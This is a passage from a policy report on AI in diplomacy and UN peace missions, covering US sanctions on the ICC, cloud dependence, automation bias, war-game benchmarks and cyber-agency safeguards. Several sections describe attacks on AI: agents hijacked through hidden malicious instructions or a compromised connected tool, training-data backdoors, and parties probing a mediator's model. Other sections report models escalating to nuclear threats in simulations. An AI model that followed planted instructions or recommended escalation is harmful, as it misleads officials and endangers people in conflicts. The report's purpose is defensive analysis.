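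China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Chinese Communist Party leaves no real boundary between the state, the military and private companies.

A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does the same for embassies' archives. But if a government secretly demands files from a cloud company, the UN's lawyers may never see the demand, so the protection depends on the company recognising that the files are protected and refusing.

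Customers can encrypt their files with their own keys, as Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). This protects stored files well but gives less protection when AI processes them, because an ordinary hosted model needs readable text to write a summary. Some chips can shield text while they process it, but then the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

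### The prosecutor's email account

The best-known dispute over a loss of service involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which prosecutes war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over the Court's investigations of Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel. The US Treasury then put the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to anyone on that list without permission.

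In May 2025, Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (PBS, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, also denied ending services to the Court. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Court staff had complained about one man's account and Microsoft denied cutting off the whole organisation. In its statement, Microsoft confirmed that the official had lost access but did not identify who had disconnected him.

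In February 2026 Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that the Court had made the decision and that Microsoft had not ended the service. He compared the Court to Parliament, whose own IT department decides who has email. One MP answered that Khan would have had no reason to give up his own account.

Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company again said that it had been in contact with the Court throughout and had never suspended its services. Briefly also reports that Microsoft maintains the Court decided on user access, so the correction did not settle who disconnected Khan.

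The account was closed because of the sanctions, whoever closed it. If the Court had refused to close it, Microsoft would have had to choose between serving the Court and complying with US law. A supplier would face the same choice over an official's account with an AI assistant.

### What the Court and European governments did next

The International Criminal Court began to replace Microsoft's software. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would adopt openDesk, an office package from ZenDiS, which the German state owns (Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025)). According to The Stack, openDesk combines at least nine open-source products. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) reported that the move covered about 1,800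 workstations.

By September 2026 the Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The move away from Microsoft may be incomplete, since Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* reported the next month that officials were still concerned about reliance on its products.

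On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. It had already listed 17 people, including the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, whom it added in August (OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026)). One licence, with no stated end date, still allows telecommunications, enterprise software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. It does not allow services to the judges and prosecutors whom the US has listed individually. The restrictions are therefore less drastic than in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026), which described the Court as cut off from American technology companies. National Law Review's summary does not mention AI models, so lawyers would have to decide whether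 a chatbot counts as enterprise software.

A broader licence for expenses such as salaries, rent and routine contracts ends on 7 April 2027. In an announcement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), Washington warns that it can adjust this licence depending on whether the Court's member states address US concerns. A licence like this gives a government more leverage than a complete cut-off, because the government can keep changing the terms.

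Anderson (2026) reports in *US sanctions* that the scholar Benjamin Thorne thinks Washington may see the Court as an "institutional pilot". The UN has similar dependencies. Martínez and Volpi Hiebert (2025) point out in *Techno Solutionism and the Business of Conflict in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* that Microsoft manages cloud infrastructure and apps for several UN agencies. The company is also building the UN human rights office a dashboard for early warning of violations.

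Eight governments, including those of Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected to the October sanctions in a joint statement. The European Union could go further by activating its blocking statute, a 1996 law that can forbid European companies from complying with particular foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". Reboul (*The Clock Is Ticking*, 2026) urges the European Commission to use the statute before the licence expires. On 4 December 2026, Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath would not say whether the Commission would do so (News, *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions*, 2026). The Commission had published a notice encouraging European companies to keep serving the Court.

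Some European companies had already decided the risk was too great. The Russian trade publication CNews reported that the Dutch cloud and secure-email provider ProcoliX dropped its contracts with the Court in September, before the US listed the Court itself. The United States can put a foreign company on its sanctions list for giving a listed body technological support. If the blocking statute applied, a European supplier could face a penalty at home for dropping the Court and would still risk US sanctions for serving it.

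### Contributing countries and reach-back

Contributing countries own some of the sensors that peace missions rely on. Druet cites drones that reconnaissance units flew in Mali and phone-interception devices, called IMSI catchers, in the DR Congo mission's Force Intervention Brigade. An IMSI catcher imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal the identity numbers of their SIM cards. This gives the operator a list of the phones in the area. Some versions can also intercept calls.

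UN rules apply to this equipment, but so do national laws in many cases, which may limit what a contingent can share with the mission and how it stores its data. Under reach-back, the contingent sends its recordings to its own capital, where analysts process them and return the results. Druet explains that this conflicts with UN rules on who owns the information and disrupts the record of who has held it. The UN's cybersecurity systems no longer cover the data, and the UN loses control over its use.

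Suppose a contingent's drone films a road for six hours, and officials in its capital send the mission a paragraph and two photographs. If they leave out a convoy that belongs to an ally, the mission will not know about it, even though they have not altered the footage or put a false entry in the mission's database. The mission could find out only by asking for the full recording, which national rules may not allow the contingent to share.

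AI gives countries another reason to process data at home because image-recognition models need powerful computers and the pictures used to train them may be secret. The mission may then receive a list of detected vehicles without being able to test the model that produced it.

Contributing countries have legitimate reasons for this practice. Raw footage shows how good a sensor is, which an army may not want officers from dozens of other countries to know. Druet accepts that national security systems may be robust, and cites no case in which a country misused data from reach-back. But a mission would have trouble detecting misuse. For example, a list of phones detected near a UN human rights office could help identify witnesses, and the host state could ask a friendly government for it.

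A contributing country can also withdraw its unit along with the unit's equipment. The mission in Mali depended on a changing series of drone suppliers, including Saab, Airbus, a British subsidiary of Thales, and Israel Aerospace Industries, according to Martínez and Volpi Hiebert. Each change may bring new data formats and sharing rules, which could make it harder for a forecasting program to compare this year's pictures with last year's.

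### What a host state can read and switch off

A status-of-forces agreement sets out a mission's rights on the host state's territory. The UN's 1990 model text gives a mission freedom of movement, makes its premises inviolable and lets it run its own radio and satellite systems. According to Druet, these agreements generally allow confidential communication within the mission, with UN headquarters and with outside bodies such as the ICC. A host state that reads a mission's email is therefore probably violating the agreement.

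That gives the mission grounds for a complaint but does not stop the interception. The protection may also be weaker for peacekeepers who take part in offensive operations, as the Force Intervention Brigade has done. Druet explains that the law of war probably allows their opponents to spy on their plans. The limits on what a mission may do to block a host state's surveillance are also unsettled.

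Even under the model agreement, the mission and the government have to agree on radio frequencies. Flights often also need clearance. Martínez and Volpi Hiebert report that the Central African Republic bans drones from some of its airspace, and that the UN mission there has spent less on drones than it budgeted. A forecasting tool that relied on drone pictures would then have the least data on areas the government had chosen to close to drones.

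Internet access gives a host state similar leverage. A mission that relies on AI models in distant data centres cannot use them when its connection is down. It can use a satellite link instead, as the mission in Mali did, but it needs radio spectrum for the link and has to bring the terminals into the country.

A host state's ability to read a mission's messages can also distort peace talks. If the UN's security keeps out an armed group but not the government, only one side learns what the mediator has written. In such cases, Druet suggests sharing as much as possible with everyone or keeping as few digital records as possible. Keeping few records would also leave an AI assistant with little material to use.

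The host state's strongest means of control is its influence over whether the mission can stay. After a decade, the UN mission in Mali ended under pressure from the military government, and the UN lost its patrols and sensors there.

### The price of independence

Druet recommends that the UN own and operate its surveillance devices where possible, which would keep recordings out of national capitals. This would be hard to afford after the recent budget cuts, because the UN would have to pay for pilots, technicians and spare parts as well as drones. The UN would also still depend on manufacturers, some of them closely tied to national defence industries. A government that bans flights in its airspace can ground a UN-owned drone as easily as a contingent's.

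For language models, the equivalent is to run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. If a ministry runs the model on its own computers, the developer cannot read its questions, hand them to a government or switch the model off.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, to be about eight months behind the frontier. It rated the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The gap of 460 points therefore means that

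odds for GPT-5.5 ÷ odds for DeepSeek V4 Pro = 3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent chance of solving, DeepSeek would have about a 7 percent chance. If GPT-5.5's chance were 99 percent, DeepSeek's would be about 89 percent, so the gap matters less for easy work. The gap also varied widely between tests. GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek 90 percent on one set of science questions, but on a test of translating programs between programming languages they scored 78 and 44 percent. CAISI did not test the summarising or translation that a foreign ministry needs.

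Local models can also be worse at resisting hidden instructions. NIST found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. A ministry that chose a local model to keep its files from the supplier might then have them stolen through an email containing such instructions.

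Choosing an open-weight model creates a new dependence on its developer. Running Kimi K2 Thinking locally would keep a ministry's questions from Moonshot AI, but would not remove any political slant or backdoor acquired in training. An American open-weight model avoids the Chinese slant but is somewhat lower in quality. On a multilingual knowledge test run by CAISI, Kimi scored 83.2 percent, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 77.7 percent and its commercial GPT-5 87.7 percent.

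A ministry that wants to keep its cables private has to buy or rent powerful chips and employ people to run them, even if staff rarely use the tool. The chips and the people who run them make up most of the cost. At DeepSeek's listed price of $1.74 per million word fragments, using its own service to read the State Department's 6,300 daily cables would cost about $15 a day if each were 1,000 words long. However, DeepSeek would then receive the cables.

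National clouds spread these costs across many government offices, but they offer less choice. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's cloud offered about 10,000 AI services, about 1,800 of them available from Britain. Microsoft also offers Azure Local, which can run some kinds of work while temporarily disconnected. The company promises to defend government customers in US courts, but the MP Charlie Maynard replied that it would probably comply if the US government insisted.

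The Court's move to openDesk means it now depends on a company owned by the German state instead of an American one. Germany is a member of the Court and opposes the sanctions, so its interests are closer to the Court's for now. The Court could also move the code to another host because openDesk is open source, though that would take effort.

Larger organisations take years to switch. Contracts and file formats tie customers to one provider, and van Kempen says most organisations that leave Microsoft do so gradually. They therefore depend on two suppliers during the change. The Dutch government is developing its own work environment for public offices, with trials in eight municipalities. Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* reports that the first stable version should be ready by the end of 2027, months after the Court's broader US licence runs out.

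## How manipulated AI output affects decisions

A false AI answer does harm only when someone acts on it. Usually an analyst reads the output, a senior official shortens it for a briefing, and a minister or commander decides what to do. Any of them can catch the error, but they can also pass it on without the details that would have exposed it.

### How caveats disappear

Suppose a patrol reports that a trader saw about forty armed men cross a river, but that it could not confirm this. An AI tool's summary says that forty armed men reportedly crossed. The analyst's note says that forty fighters have crossed, and the commander hears that the armed group has broken the ceasefire. If one of the group's enemies paid the trader to invent the story, these rewordings have given the commander a reason to act on it, even though none of them was meant to mislead.

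If each of the three steps had an 80 percent chance of keeping the caveat, it would survive all three only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³). The 80 percent is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a planted claim that looks doubtful at first can still succeed.

AI summaries tend to leave out limits stated in the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. The odds of a sweeping conclusion, such as one about all patients instead of only those studied, were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The rate could be higher or lower for cables and patrol reports, which are different kinds of text.

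Models also tend to give decisive answers with few hedging words, according to research cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds in foreign policy, officials would learn least about uncertainty during a crisis. Confident wording is also a poor guide to accuracy. Work summarised in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty.

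### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The best evidence on military staff comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The paper compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a 2022 survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

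Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, where a careful look gave the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians did so 9.0 percent of the time.

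Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent of the time, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Distrust can still be deadly, as it was in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

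In this task, people were about as likely to change their answers after advice from AI as after advice from a human analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. Neither this difference nor the one among civilians was statistically significant.

The researchers think that military training probably explains the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it. It also provides little evidence about desk officers, because the cadets could consult an aircraft guide, while an officer reading a summary of a distant skirmish may have nothing to check it against. The experiment measured only errors that people make by following wrong advice. It could not measure the effect of omissions, such as when a hidden instruction makes a tool leave out a treaty clause.

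### Whether warnings and explanations help

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the tool had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when warned it was still in testing. The warning made almost no difference to civilians, whose rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The drop among cadets covers good advice as well as bad, so the warning made them more cautious but not necessarily better at spotting errors.

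Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An attacker may therefore do best to plant a single false summary in a tool that has been right for months and that staff already trust.

Showing sources seems to help more than a general warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared AI answers. They relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers listed sources. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers even more, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer convincing. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding AI-written analysis did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend.

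None of these experiments involved deliberate manipulation. A link to a planted page that looks like local news might reassure a reader who doesn't open it or doesn't recognise the site. The benefit of sources therefore depends on whether officials know who owns each outlet.

### Models as foreign-policy advisers

If an official asks a model what to do, and not just what happened, manipulation can affect the recommendation directly. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested models in this role in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), where five models acted as the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Except for GPT-4, they seldom de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios. The researchers suggested, but did not test,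 that the models had learned from academic writing that concentrates on how conflicts escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by another team that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI then built a larger test. This was the 2025 benchmark in which Jensen and colleagues found that models often urged more restraint on China and Russia than on the United States and Britain. Its 400 scenarios cover escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and must choose between accepting the border and sending in troops. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by swapping countries in and out.

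When the only choice was whether to use force, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models) recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. With three options, the smaller Llama model recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one, so a ministry could get different advice from the same files by changing only the size of its model.

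Newer models still escalate in simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

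GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four games without one and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. But a rival government can easily put a deadline into a model's input by announcing an ultimatum, real or not.

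*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of six models with those of students at American universities who had received the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random guessing would produce with three to six options. The models explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation even as their actions became more severe, so an official who read only the explanations could underestimate the severity of the recommended action.

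Students are not experienced negotiators, and a model that matches them is not necessarily right. None of these tests has a correct answer, so they show what influences models' advice but not whether the advice is good.

### Names, wording and false facts

An attacker can shift some models' judgement of a policy by changing who appears to support it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two dull, technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for sharing reports of cyberattacks. Only the name of the power backing each proposal changed. He repeated the test while asking the models to justify their scores.

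| Model | US | EU | China | Russia | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Suspicion of a sponsor can be reasonable, especially for a shared cybersecurity system, but nobody asked the models to judge the sponsor, and a bare score doesn't show how much the sponsor affected it. A government that wanted to block a proposal could plant a story that Moscow supports it. Asking the models for reasons is not a reliable safeguard, because it narrowed the gap in Gemini's scores but opened a large one in DeepSeek's. The samples are small, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and sponsor.

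The country a model advises can affect its recommendations more than wording designed to raise the pressure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 9,514 questions to eight models five times each. In escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

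The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, another Chinese model. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

Models often change their advice even without manipulation. When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that five earlier models also gave inconsistent advice in crisis simulations.

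This randomness makes tampering hard to detect. Suppose a ministry suspects that someone has slipped alarming sentences into a briefing file, raising the chance of a hawkish recommendation from 20 to 28 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need to run the model on each version about

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 440 times

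The official who received the recommendation probably ran it once.

A more capable model may not be harder to sway. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave 14 models invented data with a known correct conclusion. The models most likely to reach that conclusion under neutral conditions were often also the most likely to abandon it when the request pushed them towards another.

The foreign-policy tests above varied names, framing and deadlines, but they did not insert a false fact into an otherwise accurate file and measure the effect on the advice. The audits of Russian propaganda showed that models repeat planted claims in factual answers. A false report of troop movements would probably also change a model's recommendation, but how much is unknown.

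### Unequal information in mediation

A mediator often learns things that the parties will not tell each other. Suppose a government is willing to pull its troops back by up to 30 kilometres, and an armed group would accept as little as 10. Both would accept any distance in that range, and a mediator who knows both limits might suggest 20. If the government can read the mediator's AI notes, it can offer 10 and refuse to go further, and the group may accept this worse deal without knowing that the government has seen its limit.

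If the armed group discovers the leak, it will probably stop confiding in the mediator. The mediator then can't tell that a deal is possible, and the talks may fail even though both sides would accept 20 kilometres. A suspected leak could do the same damage, so a party that wants the talks to fail has a reason to spread a false rumour that its opponent can read the mediator's files.

A party might also predict the mediator's analysis without stealing anything. If it knows which model the mediator uses, it can put the same public documents into that model hundreds of times and see what the model usually recommends. It can then test which phrases in its own statements make its position look more reasonable. This works best when the model gives consistent answers, which is also what makes it dependable for the mediator. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that all five of Gemini's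 answers agreed on 72 percent of escalation questions, compared with 25 percent for DeepSeek.

The prediction would be less accurate if the mediator kept private notes or treated the model's suggestions as one opinion among several. People may also consider more possibilities than models do. *AI and the Future of Foreign Policy*, a student brief (Chu, Elango and colleagues, 2025), describes an exercise in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek identified the same broad themes as 28 human participants but a narrower range of specific outcomes.

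A government can pay analysts to run such tests, while a small armed group or a women's organisation at the talks probably can't. And if a model rates proposals lower because of who backs them, as in Chupilkin's experiment, a party aligned with Russia or China could fairly complain about a mediator who relied on it. These points are inferred from how bargaining and the models work, since none of these sources documents a case in which a party exploited a mediator's AI tool.

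### Whether diplomats would catch the error anyway

Diplomats have long dealt with lies. They compare an ambassador's report with those of allies, intelligence services and the press, and governments seldom base a major decision on one document. Deception also worked without AI. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested largely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had invented it. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that intelligence officials had failed to pass on serious doubts about him.

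This reply is strongest for slow decisions with many participants, such as whether to sign a treaty, and weaker for a commander who must send the only spare patrol somewhere within the hour. It also assumes that the people doing the checking have enough time and knowledge. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, an opinion piece, argues that the experienced officials best able to correct AI output may be the ones a ministry cuts to save money. It cites a 2024 review of experiments, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, particularly when making decisions.

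Comparing reports also works only if their errors are independent. Suppose three officials each have a 30 percent chance of missing a false claim. If they work separately from different sources, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If all three read the same AI summary, and it omits the only sign of doubt, the chance could be close to 30 percent. A lying informant seldom misleads several governments at once, but Pozniak and Sania (2026) warn in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that a single AI flaw could, because ministries and their allies may rely on the same suppliers and similar models.

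AI may therefore increase the risk more by reaching many readers at once and leading them to similar mistakes than by persuading each reader. The cadets responded similarly to human and AI advice, which fits that view, but identifying aircraft is very different from judging a ceasefire.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Little public research tests AI in real foreign-policy work. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI in statecraft, seven of which used games or similar substitutes. They propose testing separate tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or reviewing draft clauses, and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. They also propose scoring whether a system keeps caveats and resists manipulation.

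To measure what manipulation adds, such an experiment would need working diplomats or mission analysts and a falsehood planted in the files. Some would read an AI summary of the files and others a summary written by a colleague, with a clean set of files for comparison. The extra harm from AI would be

(wrong decisions with planted files − wrong decisions with clean files), using AI summaries

minus the same difference using human summaries. If the result were close to zero, AI would be one more way to deliver an old kind of lie. Some of the planted files should have a true fact removed instead of a false one added, because the West Point experiment could not test omissions. The researchers should also follow each claim up to the person who decides, to see where its caveat disappears.

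Even a well-designed experiment would miss the effect of many officials using the same tool for months. Ministries could study this effect by keeping the AI summaries used in important decisions and later comparing them with the original documents. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or their suppliers may already have run secret evaluations, so the evidence gap may be smaller than the public record suggests.

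## Proposed safeguards for ministries and intelligence-sharing

Governments that share intelligence usually send finished reports and keep the interviews, intercepted calls and pictures behind them. The partner can judge the wording and the sender's reputation, but often can't check where a claim began. Before the Iraq war, German intelligence handled the defector Curveball and passed on his claims, but American officers had almost no chance to question him.

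AI gives false claims more ways to spread through intelligence-sharing. Suppose an AI tool in a foreign ministry summarises a planted article about a troop build-up and drops the caveat. The ministry sends its assessment to an ally, where another AI tool merges it with other papers. The ally then writes in a report that "partner reporting indicates" a build-up. When that report comes back, the ministry's retrieval tool lists it as a second source, so the ministry's own mistake appears to be confirmed. Repeated reports can mislead a peace mission in the same way, but here both papers are official and neither mentions the article.

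Most published safeguards protect data and models inside one organisation. Far fewer cover what happens when a report crosses a border.

### Guidance from allied cyber agencies

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts, sets out ten practices for securing the data used to train and run AI. They include using authoritative sources, recording where data came from, signing and encrypting it, and limiting who can read it. The agencies also advise buyers to ask a model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, though a developer could truthfully certify this even if the data contained a backdoor that nobody had found.

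A second guide, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), covers suppliers. Australia's cyber agency wrote the original, and seven other countries' agencies signed a revised version in March 2026, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The agencies recommend that buyers keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the datasets, models and software inside a system. They also recommend contracts that cover audit rights, continuity of service and limits on the supplier's use of customer data. Such a contract would help in a dispute with a supplier, but it can't override sanctions or a government order.

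The strictest advice concerns AI agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. A ministry that followed this advice could let an agent book meeting rooms, but could not run an embassy agent that reads cables, handles incoming mail and sends replies.

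The agencies explain their caution with an invented example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so nobody notices for some time. To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. They also want a person to approve high-stakes actions, and they want logs that the agent cannot edit. They acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature.

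Keeping AI away from sensitive work also has drawbacks. In the foreword to a report by CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, British intelligence leaders warn that without AI they risk "drowning in data" and missing new threats.

### How the main safeguards work and where they fail

**Signed datasets.** A publisher can sign a dataset, as a camera signs a photograph under the C2PA standard, so that anyone who downloads it can check whether it has changed. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that an altered file matches the original's fingerprint by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Signing would stop someone from swapping the pictures at lapsed web addresses, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues found. It does not stop material that was already false when the publisher signed it, as NCSC-NZ acknowledges. If an official lies to an ambassador and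 the embassy signs a cable repeating the lie, the signature is still valid.

**Provenance records.** The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that staff can add to but not edit. In a typical design, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder who rewrote a paragraph in a stored cable would therefore leave a trace, which they might not in an ordinary shared folder. This safeguard fails if the intruder uses a stolen identity. The intruders in the Greek break-in that CrowdStrike described forged an administrator's pass, so a ledger would record any edits they made under the administrator's name.

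**Access by classification.** The NSA and its partners advise organisations to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A summary of a secret cable is then also secret, which should stop an officer from pasting it into ordinary email. The rule does not protect against false documents with the correct classification, nor does it cover what a model can infer by combining harmless files. A thousand unclassified travel bookings may reveal a secret meeting, and the answer would still count as unclassified. The rule also makes sharing harder, because one secret paragraph in the input restricts everything the model writes from it.

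**Checks on outside data and models.** The 2026 revision of the supply chain guide added a quarantine stage. Staff store and scan outside data on isolated machines, and move it to internal systems only if it passes. For models, the agencies recommend file formats that hold only numbers, because some older formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. They cite 2025 research showing that infected models still got past the checks of popular sharing platforms. Quarantine and safe formats can stop hidden code, but not a backdoor in the model's numbers. The agencies add that it is hard to verify how well many scanning tools work.

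**Monitoring for drift.** Drift is the gradual change in real-world data that makes a trained model less accurate. The NSA and its partners suggest as a rule of thumb that slow change is probably drift, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. If a ministry's early warning tool raised an alarm whenever reports of troop movements grew by more than 20 percent in a week, it would catch a sudden flood of planted reports. But an attacker who increased the number of reports by 5 percent a week would nearly double it in 14 weeks without setting off the alarm. A genuine offensive would set it off at once, so in foreign affairs an abrupt change is weak evidence of tampering.

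Some of the 2025 advice already looks doubtful. The agencies suggest adding clean training data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that more clean text did not protect models against a simple backdoor. The agencies also suggest that developers trust web material only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison many of them, but the Pravda network's stories could already pass that test.

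### Closed systems inside ministries

Jovan Kurbalija, who heads DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, calls their unofficial use of public chatbots "shadow AI". He warns that officials' requests add up over time to a detailed picture of a country's concerns. *When AI use turns dangerous for diplomats* summarises his argument and was published by Digital Watch, a news service his foundation runs.

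Kurbalija thinks bans and awareness campaigns rarely change what people do, so ministries should build their own systems and keep every question, document and answer inside them. He considers this technically feasible and affordable with open-source models, and blames delays in building such systems on how ministries manage their knowledge. Small ministries may find the chips and technicians too expensive, though.

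France uses a system of this kind. Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats* describes DiploIA, which has transcribed and translated for the foreign ministry since May 2025. It handles roughly 100 languages and processes an hour of recorded conversation in a couple of minutes. The ministry runs it in two data centres of its own, and Virginie Rozière, the ministry's digital director, says no content passes through outside platforms. DiploIA launched without a chatbot because staff had not asked for one.

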